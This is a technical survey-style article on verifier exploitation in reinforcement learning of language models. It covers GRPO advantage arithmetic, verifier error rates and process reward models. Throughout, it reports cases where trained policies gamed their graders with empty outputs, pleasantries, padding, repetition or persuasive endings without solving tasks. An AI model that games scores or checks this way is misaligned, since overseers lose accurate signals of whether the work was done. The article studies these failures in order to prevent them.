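# Verifier exploitation in reinforcement learning: when verifier confidence rises and task success does not

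## Verifiers, step scores and task success

Verifier exploitation is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model learns to get high scores from an automatic grader without getting better at the task. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program or second model called the *verifier* scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Developers use this method to improve large language models at mathematics and programming, and lately at medicine, science and open-ended writing, where success is much harder to check.

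When a model exploits its verifier, the verifier's mean score rises while the share of tasks completed stays flat. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured both while training a small language model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. The mean score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never got past 3–4%, about one of the thirty problems. With a different verifier, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within the first hundred steps and accuracy fell to zero. The rise in scores on work that was still wrong is the evidence against the verifiers. Flat accuracy proves little by itself, because a model this small would struggle with these problems under any reward.

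### The training loop

In each round of training, the trainer draws a task, such as a competition problem, from a fixed set. The policy writes several outputs for it, which differ because a language model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The verifier gives each output a numerical score. The optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the next round starts from the changed policy. As training continues, the verifier therefore scores outputs that its own earlier scores helped to shape, rather than a fixed set of answers.

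The *environment reward* records whether the policy accomplished the task. The *proxy reward* is the number that training uses in its place. The two are nearly the same for short numerical answers. For other tasks, even a check on the end result may be only a proxy. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points to runs that satisfy the test on the final state exactly and still fail the task. An *oracle* is a trusted check of success, but it usually takes too many resources or is too narrow to use on every output.

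Most current runs turn scores into updates by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each output only with the other outputs for the same task. For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, output $i$ receives the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the policy writes four answers and only the first is right. A sound verifier returns 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Now suppose the verifier also wrongly accepts the second answer.

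| Answer | Reward, sound verifier | Advantage | Reward, one wrong acceptance | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

The wrong answer now gets the same push as the right one, and the right one's push is smaller than before. If the policy had written no right answers, a single wrong answer accepted by the verifier would have received the full +1.73.

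When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to that update. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals the group's standard deviation times a contrast between the accepted and the rejected outputs. With $k$ of $G$ outputs accepted, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is largest for an even split. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, they put the share of groups with all outputs accepted or all rejected at 44% for groups of eight.

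Many verifiers return graded scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how widely those scores are spread. Scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 give advantages of +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. So do scores of 0.909, 0.906, 0.905 and 0.904. Scores that barely differ therefore change the policy about as much as scores that differ widely. Trainers usually add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, commonly the one that training started from.

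### Kinds of verifier

A *rule checker* extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, by matching text or by symbolic algebra. A *test suite* runs a program the policy wrote and compares its results with the expected results. Both are ordinary code and typically return 1 or 0. A *model judge* is a language model that reads the output, often alongside a reference answer, and gives a verdict.

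A *rubric judge* is a model judge with a list of weighted criteria for the particular task. In the medical and scientific training runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 2 and misses one worth 3 scores 0.7. Rubrics can also list faults and give credit for avoiding them, though these rubrics gave every criterion a positive weight.

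Verifiers normally give an *outcome score*, one number for the finished output. A long derivation that ends in a wrong answer then gets a zero, which doesn't show which step went wrong. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a learned model that gives a *process score* to each intermediate step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative PRMs, which map a partial solution directly to a number, from generative PRMs, which first write a critique of the step and then score it.

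Under outcome scoring, every token in an output gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version, in which the trainer normalises all the step scores in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. Other set-ups first reduce the step scores to a single number. Tiwari and colleagues did this differently for each of the two PRMs in their runs. One PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, so they took its score at the last step. The other looks for the first error, so they took the lowest score of any step. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 gets 0.8 by the first method and 0.3 by the second. Neither number shows that the final answer is right, and a solution can have acceptable steps without reaching an answer.

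### Error rates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines two error rates for a verifier. The *false positive rate*, $\rho^+$, is the probability that the verifier accepts an output given that the output is wrong. The *false negative rate*, $\rho^-$, is the probability that it rejects an output given that the output is right.

Rule checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones and found that over 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but that on average they rejected 14% of right answers, typically because of a difference in format, such as "3 hours" for "180 minutes". Model judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On one standard mathematics benchmark, Gupta and Joshi report a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives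 for a rule checker, and a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6% for a language model. But what a verifier tests matters more than whether it uses rules or a model. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model must infer a logical rule from examples. The checker was deterministic code, but it tested only whether the output sorted the given examples correctly, and it accepted outputs that contained no general rule.

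Published error rates need a look at the denominator. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models, criterion by criterion, on medical answers:

| Judge | Agreement | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
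| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

Each row adds up to 100% apart from rounding, so the percentages are shares of all criteria. The false positive rate in the strict sense is a share of only the unmet criteria, so it must be higher.

Even a low false positive rate can swamp a weak policy. Take one that succeeds 4% of the time, and a verifier with $\rho^+$ of 5% and $\rho^-$ of 10%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 40 are right and the verifier accepts 36 of them; 960 are wrong and it accepts 48. More than half of the rewarded outputs are failures. In general, for a success rate $p$,

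$$\text{mean score} = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,p$$

which here comes to 0.084. If the two rates held still and summed to less than one, the mean score could rise only when success rose. The curves part because the rates move as the policy changes. The dangerous errors are *exploitable false positives*, wrong acceptances whose trigger the policy can find and reproduce.

### Three things called verifier confidence

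"Verifier confidence" refers to three quantities that can change independently. It mainly means the verifier's score, read as the probability that an output is good and averaged over the policy's current outputs. This average rises during verifier exploitation. It depends on the policy as much as on the verifier, so it can rise even if the verifier doesn't change.

It can also mean the verifier's certainty in a single verdict. Many generative PRMs get their score from the raw values, $q$, that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no" as its next token, as Zheng and colleagues set out:

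$$r = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}} + e^{q_{\text{no}}}}$$

Values of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a score of 0.88. This score can be read as an 88% chance that the step is correct only if 88% of steps with that score are correct. A score of 0.02 is a very confident rejection, so a verifier can be highly confident in every verdict and still have a mean score near zero.

In the remaining sense, the confidence is the policy's own, because the policy grades itself. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, divide the rewards used for this self-grading into two families (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Certainty-based rewards favor a policy that concentrates its probability on few tokens. Ensemble-based rewards favor agreement among the policy's answers. Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times, giving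 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The five answers of 12 earn the reward, so if the correct answer is 15, training pushes the policy away from it.

He et al. found that performance under self-grading rewards rose and then fell with every method they tried. Self-grading reinforces whatever the policy already favours, so it helps only where the answers the policy is more confident in are more likely to be correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the decline to wrong majority answers. Training on the policy's own majority answers brought an early gain and then a rapid decline, and the accuracy of those answers was already falling before the sharp drop. When the experimenters masked the wrong ones, performance stabilised.

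### Plateau, divergence and collapse

Gupta and Joshi name two patterns in which the proxy reward rises but task success does not. Success stalls in a *plateau* and falls in *divergence*. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats divergence as the characteristic sign of *reward hacking*, the older and broader term for gaming any reward. *Collapse* has no agreed definition, but researchers mostly use it when success drops to near zero or far below its starting level, often as the outputs shrink to one repeated form.

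A small change in the verifier can determine whether task success collapses or levels off. In an experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues planted faults in a checker for arithmetic tasks. With a sound checker, the policy ended up solving 85.6% of tasks at the first attempt. When the checker also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", success collapsed to 0.6%. When it instead accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", success levelled off at 64.3%.

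Outside such controlled tasks, the label depends on the choice of oracle. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy on the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, the cheap and fairly weak judge in the table above, and its training reward rose steeply. When a panel of three stronger models scored the same outputs on the same rubrics, the scores rose much less and then levelled off, which is a plateau. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, which is divergence. A policy trained on the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was still improving on HealthBench at its last checkpoint. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact steps deserve little weight, but the rising score under the weak judge did not indicate when to stop training.

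### Early history

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can be gamed. They called a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but less true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every useful proxy is therefore hackable, but the proof doesn't establish how much damage to expect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage for learned reward models, which predict human preferences. They used a large "gold" model in place of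 human judges, trained smaller proxies on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, following $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The Tülu 3 project later coined the term "verifiable rewards" for rewards from programmatic checks, and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. Many researchers assumed that such checks would be hard to game, but they work only for answers that a rule can assess. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports little difference between rule-based and model-based verifiers when training on mostly numerical answers, but a large one when the answers are complex mathematical expressions, where a strong model judge became very important. Answers in medicine, science and open-ended writing are even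 harder to check by rule, and training in those areas has gone back to learned verifiers.

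## How step scores come apart from task success

Step scores can diverge from task success in two ways. First, a process reward model learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, and those labels rarely record whether the attempt containing the step succeeded. Second, the calculation that turns step scores into a policy update can be flawed. Either problem lets a policy earn more reward without completing more tasks.

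### What the labels measure

The most direct way to label a step is to have a person judge it. PRM800K, a public dataset from 2023, contains human judgments of each step in worked solutions to mathematics problems. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used it to train a PRM to classify each step as correct or not. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used the same data but had the PRM locate the first error, because "correct" has no clear meaning for a step that builds on a mistake. Because human labels measure the correctness of individual steps, a solution that stops after one true sentence counts as error-free even if it hasn't solved the problem.

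Monte Carlo labels replace the annotator with repeated attempts. The developer has a policy finish a partial solution many times and counts the successes. In the version that *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used for comparison, the policy finished each partial attempt 16 times, and the step got a 1 if any of the 16 succeeded. If each completion succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of a 1 is $1-(1-q)^{16}$, which is 56% for $q$ = 5% and 97% for $q$ = 20%. That label marks steps from which success is possible, even if unlikely. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) instead averages the results, which estimates the chance of eventual success. Both labels depend on the policy that made the attempts, so a wrong step scores well if that policy usually repairs it, and a sound step scores badly if the policy can't finish the problem.

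The easiest label to obtain is a model's judgment. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, had one language model score every turn of a video-editing agent and averaged three votes. Such a judge is given the step and its history but not the end of the attempt, so its score measures whether the step looks like something a competent worker would do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained on plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

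Model judgments do fairly well on the narrower task of finding errors in fixed solutions. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which Monte Carlo labels generalised worse than labels from a judge or a human. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites results from ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step. Trained PRMs did worse on it than prompted language models when the problems fell outside the PRMs' training distribution.

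Local correctness is hardest to define for agents, which act in an environment over many turns. Xi and colleagues give the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then returns with the back button, losing almost nothing. Another agent has to leave the page where its comment belongs because it must log in before posting. A label for "correct action" would probably penalize the second agent, although only the first made a mistake.

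### How the combination rule shapes the exploit

The trainer must next combine the step scores, and the most effective way to cheat depends on the rule used to combine them. This table uses invented scores and shows the highest value for each rule in bold.

| Output | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Six restatements of the problem, then the same solution | 0.8 six times, then 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | **8.1** | 0.7 | 0.9 |
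| One safe opening sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.95 |
| Broken argument with a fluent conclusion | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.99 | 2.39 | 0.2 | **0.99** |

Adding up the step scores rewards extra steps, taking the minimum rewards saying little, and using only the last step's score rewards a good ending. Under each of these rules, another response can score higher than the honest solution.

Cheng and colleagues tested the first two rules on the open Qwen2.5 language models. Under the usual sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Their PRM gave higher scores to preliminary "thinking" steps than to steps that worked on the solution, and the policy learned to think without solving anything. In one logged example, three thinking steps came before a flawed solution. The sum made the thinking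 steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, while the minimum made every step less likely and lowered the probability of the first wrong step most. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also sums step scores, but it normalises them first, so padding is rewarded only if its steps score above the group's average.

To apply the minimum without rewriting the trainer, they multiplied each step score $r_i$ by a weight that is large for low scores:

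$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With the paper's setting of $T$ = 0.1, step scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 become 0.002, 0.297 and 0.005. These add up to 0.305, close to the lowest original score of 0.3.

Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, but at training step 270 the process reward jumped and the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model (PRM) scores each solution step from left to right, without seeing whether anything follows, so it rewarded pleasantries because they contain no mathematical error. Every run that used this PRM as its only reward eventually showed the problem.

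Even the baseline that the trainer subtracts from the reward can create an exploit. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward at each step, outputs with more steps lost more reward, so the policy learned to put everything into one step, leaving no separate steps to score.

The rule for combining step scores matters far less when a PRM only selects among finished answers. Gadetsky and colleagues picked the best of eight answers using either the last step's score or the product of all step scores. Across four policies, the average accuracies differed by at most one percentage point. Selection leaves the policy unchanged, and an unchanged policy seldom writes irrelevant text such as "Happy Birthday". Training changes what the policy writes, so good results in selection are weak evidence that a rule is safe for training.

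### The unsupervised PRM study

Cheng and colleagues concluded that exploitation is inevitable when a PRM supplies the only reward. A May 2026 study by Gadetsky and colleagues suggests that the labels used to train the PRM also make a large difference. They built a PRM without human labels or answer keys. For each possible position of the first error, they inserted a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the suspect one, then measured the probability that a general-purpose language model assigned to those signs. They scored about 13 solutions in one sequence, so that earlier solutions served as examples for later ones, and trained the PRM to choose the positions with the highest joint score. For comparison, they trained a second PRM with the same architecture on the same solutions, using human labels.

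Both PRMs then served as rewards under the minimum rule, in runs of 532 iterations with three random seeds.

| Policy | PRM from human marks | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Exploit near iteration 30: empty or near-empty outputs | Exploit near iteration 100: one correct opening step |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Exploit within 50 iterations | No exploit by the end |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Exploit after several hundred iterations | No exploit by the end |

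The PRM trained on human labels gave the empty outputs a score of about 0.65. The unsupervised PRM gave 0.98 to an output that contained only a plan to cross-multiply and a restatement of the equation. The second exploit is milder because the text is true and on topic, but it doesn't solve the problem either.

The two PRMs were about equally good at choosing the best of eight answers, with an average accuracy of 60.0% for the PRM trained on human labels and 60.1% for the unsupervised one. These results gave no indication that one of them would fail within 50 iterations.

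To find the cause of the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised PRM. With this PRM, the policy wrote its whole solution as one long step instead of producing empty outputs. They infer that the form of the exploit comes mainly from the pattern of the labels rather than from the training method. They base this on one policy and do not determine which property of the labels is responsible.

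The study also weakens the case for one of Cheng and colleagues' remedies. They had kept training stable by supplying correct answers for a tenth of the training problems and rewarding the policy for matching them. Gadetsky and colleagues added the same share of answer checks, but all three policies still learned to exploit the PRM trained on human marks. In one run with the smallest policy, the exploit appeared earlier with the checks than without them.

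### Mixing process and outcome rewards

A common precaution is to give the process score a small weight next to the outcome. Let $p_i$ be the combined process score of output $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mixed reward is

$$r_i = w\,p_i + (1-w)\,o_i$$

If process scores lie between 0 and 1 and $w$ is below one half, then in a group with both successes and failures, every success gets a higher reward than every failure, whatever the PRM returns.

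Now suppose that every output in the group fails. Each $o_i$ is then zero. Writing $\bar p$ and $s_p$ for the mean and standard deviation of the process scores, the GRPO advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{w\,p_i - w\,\bar p}{w\,s_p} = \frac{p_i - \bar p}{s_p}$$

When every attempt in a group fails, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the process score's weight, $w$. Setting $w$ = 0.01 then gives the same update as $w$ = 0.99, and the process score alone decides which failures become more likely. For example, four failed attempts with process scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The highest-scoring failure's advantage is nearly as large as the +1.73 that the only correct answer in a group of four would get. The weight also cancels when every attempt succeeds. Trainers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this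 restores the influence of $w$ only when $w\,s_p$ is about as small as the constant, where $s_p$ is the standard deviation of the group's process scores.

Early in training on hard tasks, all the outputs in a group usually fail. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $N$ outputs contains both successes and failures as $1-(1-p)^N-p^N$, where $p$ is the success rate. The term $(1-p)^N$ is the probability that every output fails. With a 5% success rate and groups of eight, it is 0.95⁸, or 66%.

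| Success rate | All fail, groups of 8 | All fail, groups of 16 | All fail, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 10% | 1% | about 0% |

These figures hold only if every task is equally hard. When difficulty varies, more groups fail completely. If the policy never solves half of the tasks and solves the other half 10% of the time, the average success rate is still 5%, but 72% of groups of eight have no successes.

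With an outcome reward alone, those groups would add nothing to the update. A main reason to use process scores is to learn from them, which works if the failures with higher scores are closer to success. If they aren't, two-thirds of the groups push the policy toward whatever the PRM scores highly, and lowering $w$ will not help.

Several trainers normalise the two rewards separately and then add them, as Zhao and colleagues do and as *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) does for agents that operate graphical interfaces:

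$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_i^{\text{process}}$$

Here the weight $\lambda$ still scales the size of the update in an all-failure group, though the process score sets its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation still magnifies trivial differences, as it does for any graded score. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a recommender whose reward was the share of people who named an item diverged after about 850 steps, though another model trained normally once the experimenters also controlled output length. Bay and Yearick analyse a variant without the division for right-or-wrong rewards. In an all-failure group, that variant would leave an advantage of $w(p_i-\bar p)$, which shrinks with both $w$ and the spread of the scores.

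An outcome term in the reward also helps only to the extent that the outcome check is sound. In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards and kept the answer checks. At step 361 the checker began to accept long, highly repetitive answers, and training collapsed within five updates. A filter that gave such answers no reward did not help much, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the filter missed.

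### Coupling within a task

Whether process scores can be trusted in all-failure groups depends on their *coupling* to success, meaning how reliably better attempts get higher scores. The obvious check is to pool many attempts and see whether the successful ones score higher. This can give the wrong answer. Consider eight attempts at an easy task and eight at a hard one:

| Task | Successful attempts | Failed attempts |
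|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7, each scoring 0.8 | 1, scoring 0.9 |
| Hard | 1, scoring 0.2 | 7, each scoring 0.3 |

Over all sixteen attempts, the PRM gives successes an average score of 0.73 and failures 0.38, and the success has the higher score in 49 of the 64 possible pairs of one success and one failure, or 77%. But within each task, every failure outscores every success. GRPO only compares attempts at the same task, so it reinforces the lone failure on the easy task, with an advantage of +2.65, and discourages the lone success on the hard task, with an advantage of −2.65.

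Monte Carlo labels make this pattern likely because the chance of eventual success is high at almost every step of an easy task and low at almost every step of a hard one. A PRM can therefore predict its labels well mostly by recognising how hard the task is.

The right measure is the share of success–failure pairs within a task in which the success scores higher, averaged over all tasks that have both successes and failures. A PRM whose scores reflect only task difficulty gets about 50%. Tasks on which every attempt failed have no such pairs, and on those tasks the process score alone determines the update. Sampling more attempts solves part of the problem. At a 5% success rate, going from 8 to 64 attempts per task cuts the share of tasks without a success from 66% to 4%.

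### Process scores for agents

Choudhury's framework, also called AgentPRM, shows both the promise of process scores for agents and the way they fail. The test bed was ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent types commands such as "go to shelf 1" to do household chores within 30 actions. The policy and the PRM were both language models with 3 billion parameters. Each round of training had three stages:

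1. The current policy played 10,000 games. Each action got a label equal to the average discounted result of all the games that passed through the same situation and action.
2. The PRM learned to predict those labels.
3. The policy trained against the PRM by online direct preference optimisation, which compares two responses and makes the one with the higher score more likely. A KL penalty kept the policy near the previous round's policy, whose games the PRM had learned from.

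Over three rounds, the success rate on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, reached 65.7% with the same prompt. Process scores can raise task success, at least when the developer keeps rebuilding the process reward model from fresh games.

In a longer run against a single PRM, success reached 82%, then began to fall after 400 training steps and eventually dropped to 70%, while the process score on validation data kept rising. The method doesn't divide by a group standard deviation, so the cancellation described above can't be the cause. Choudhury names two conditions for such failures: a policy that has drifted away from the games used to train the PRM, and a PRM trained on too few games.

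Choudhury found the decline only by measuring success, which is hard to do at scale, and leaves open how to detect it reliably without doing so. Using several PRMs, each trained on a different part of the data, did not work because all their scores rose together. The PRMs plausibly shared blind spots, since the same policy had played all the games.

Later work on agents has mostly changed what the PRM measures. Xi and colleagues train theirs to predict both the chance of eventual success and the change in that chance from one action to the next. In reinforcement learning on two game environments, the policy's task score rose more steadily with this PRM than with their other reward models. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) derives step rewards from comparisons of whole attempts, without step labels. It reports that rewards for single tokens worked less well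 than rewards for whole steps, perhaps because token rewards add noise.

Zhao and colleagues saw the two scores diverge again in October 2026, with a larger model and a different kind of task. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5 and different judges for the process and outcome scores. After update 30 of 50, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent had learned to inspect footage and gather evidence, which the process judge rewarded, but it often ran out of budget before delivering an edit. It made 166 tool calls per attempt and hit a limit in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 52 calls and 0.3% for an agent trained on outcomes alone.

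The agent with the fixed process weight outscored the outcome-only agent on the longest of the four kinds of task, 0.239 to 0.201, but scored lower across all tasks, 0.334 to 0.413. A third agent, whose process weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30, had the highest overall score, 0.447. These results fit the idea that the judge's preferences were useful early on, when the agent barely looked at the footage, and harmful once it looked at plenty of it.

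### Scoring progress instead of correctness

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that many process reward models (PRMs) score the wrong property of a step. Correctness is a poor target because a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. The chance of eventual success is also a flawed step score, because it depends on how promising the partial solution was before the step as well as on the step itself. In their illustration, one partial solution has a 60% chance of success and another has 30%. A step that lowers the first to 55% scores higher than a step that raises the second to 50%. They propose rewarding the change in the chance of success, which is −0.05 for the first step and +0.20 for the second, and call a model that predicts this change a *process advantage verifier*.

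When each step's reward is the change in the chance of success, padding such as a restatement of the problem receives no reward because it leaves that chance unchanged. If the chance runs 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 over a solution, the rewards are 0.2, 0 and 0.4, which sum to 0.6, the final value minus the first. In standard theory, adding a reward of this form to the outcome reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

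Setlur and colleagues measure a step's progress by how much it changes the chance that some policy, which they call the *prover*, will succeed. If the prover is the policy in training, the process term adds nothing to the outcome reward. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any position and a very weak one fails from almost any position, so in both cases individual steps make little difference. Setlur and colleagues proved that, for exact values and small updates, a prover helps more when its progress values vary widely among the steps the policy might take and broadly agree with the policy's own. A prover weaker than the policy can meet both conditions.

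Experiments support rewarding progress, meaning the change in a strong prover's chance of success, rather than the chance itself. When the chance itself was the reward, the policy learned to open every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which scored well because the prover was likely to succeed from there, and the policy failed to recover. With progress as the process reward, Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters ended more than 7 percentage points more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller model matched its outcome-only accuracy in a sixth of the training steps. Both process rewards were combined with an outcome reward, so the results don't show how well a progress score would work alone.

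The protection against padding also depends on accurate value estimates. If the trainer scores each step by subtracting successive outputs of one learned value model, the scores sum to the model's final estimate minus its initial one. All attempts at a task share the same initial estimate, so GRPO compares only the final estimates, and the policy can again raise its reward with a persuasive ending. If a model predicts each change directly, its errors may not cancel. When it assigns a small false gain to a filler step, the policy can collect that reward each time it repeats the step.

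## Why verifier confidence can rise while success stalls

If a policy increasingly uses an exploit on tasks it would have failed anyway, verifier confidence rises while the number of successes stays the same.

### A hundred tasks

Suppose a training set has 100 tasks, and the policy could learn to solve 40 of them. At first it solves 20. The verifier gives a score of 0.9 to a success, 0.2 to an ordinary failure and 0.85 to an exploit, such as a flawed argument with a persuasive ending.

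| Stage | Successes | Ordinary failures | Exploits | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0.34 |
| After real learning | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.48 |
| After the exploit spreads | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0.87 |
| If the exploit scores 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.95 |

Real learning raises the mean by 0.14 and the exploit raises it by another 0.39, so nearly three-quarters of the total rise comes without any increase in success. Anyone who read the final mean of 0.87 as a probability of success would expect 87 successes, but there are only 40. Any acceptance threshold below 0.85 would also pass all 60 exploits. The mean alone can't show that the early rise came from learning, because 20 successes, 22 exploits and 58 ordinary failures would also give a mean of 0.48.

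On the 40 solvable tasks, real solutions survive training only because a success scores 0.05 more than the exploit. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so even this small gap produces large advantages. In a group of four successes and four exploits, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each exploit gets −1. If the exploit scored 0.95 instead, the signs would swap, and training would replace real solutions with exploits until success collapsed.

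Even at 0.85, the exploit becomes more common early in training. In a group with one success, one exploit and six ordinary failures, the advantages are about +1.8, +1.6 and −0.6, so training reinforces the exploit almost as strongly as the success. Training discourages the exploit only once ordinary failures are rare. The third row of the table also assumes that the policy uses the exploit only on tasks it can't solve. One network handles all 100 tasks, so an exploit it learns on 60 of them could spread to the other 40.

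### Random errors mostly change the speed

Verifier errors do much less damage when they depend on nothing except whether the output is right. The earlier formula for the mean score, with false positive rate $\rho^+$ and false negative rate $\rho^-$, also applies to a single output. If $r^*$ is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$E[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

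Every output receives the $\rho^+$ term, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. What remains is a gap between right and wrong outputs of

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has $J=1$, a coin toss has $J=0$, and a verifier that prefers wrong answers has a negative $J$. The same formula works for graded scores if average scores replace the probabilities. In the example, $\rho^+$ starts at 0.2 and $\rho^-$ at 0.1, so $J$ is 0.7. The formula then gives 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34 at the start and 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48 after real learning.

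Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this gap does over a whole run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy fails a task with probability $f$, and GRPO changes $f$ at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,f^2(1-f)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, failures die out; if it is zero, nothing systematic happens; and if it is negative, failures take over. Noise that leaves $J$ positive changes the rate of learning and leaves its end point alone. At $J=0.5$, training needs roughly twice as many steps. The factor $(1-f)^2$ is zero for the 60 unsolvable tasks in the example, so the policy learns nothing from them even with a perfect verifier.

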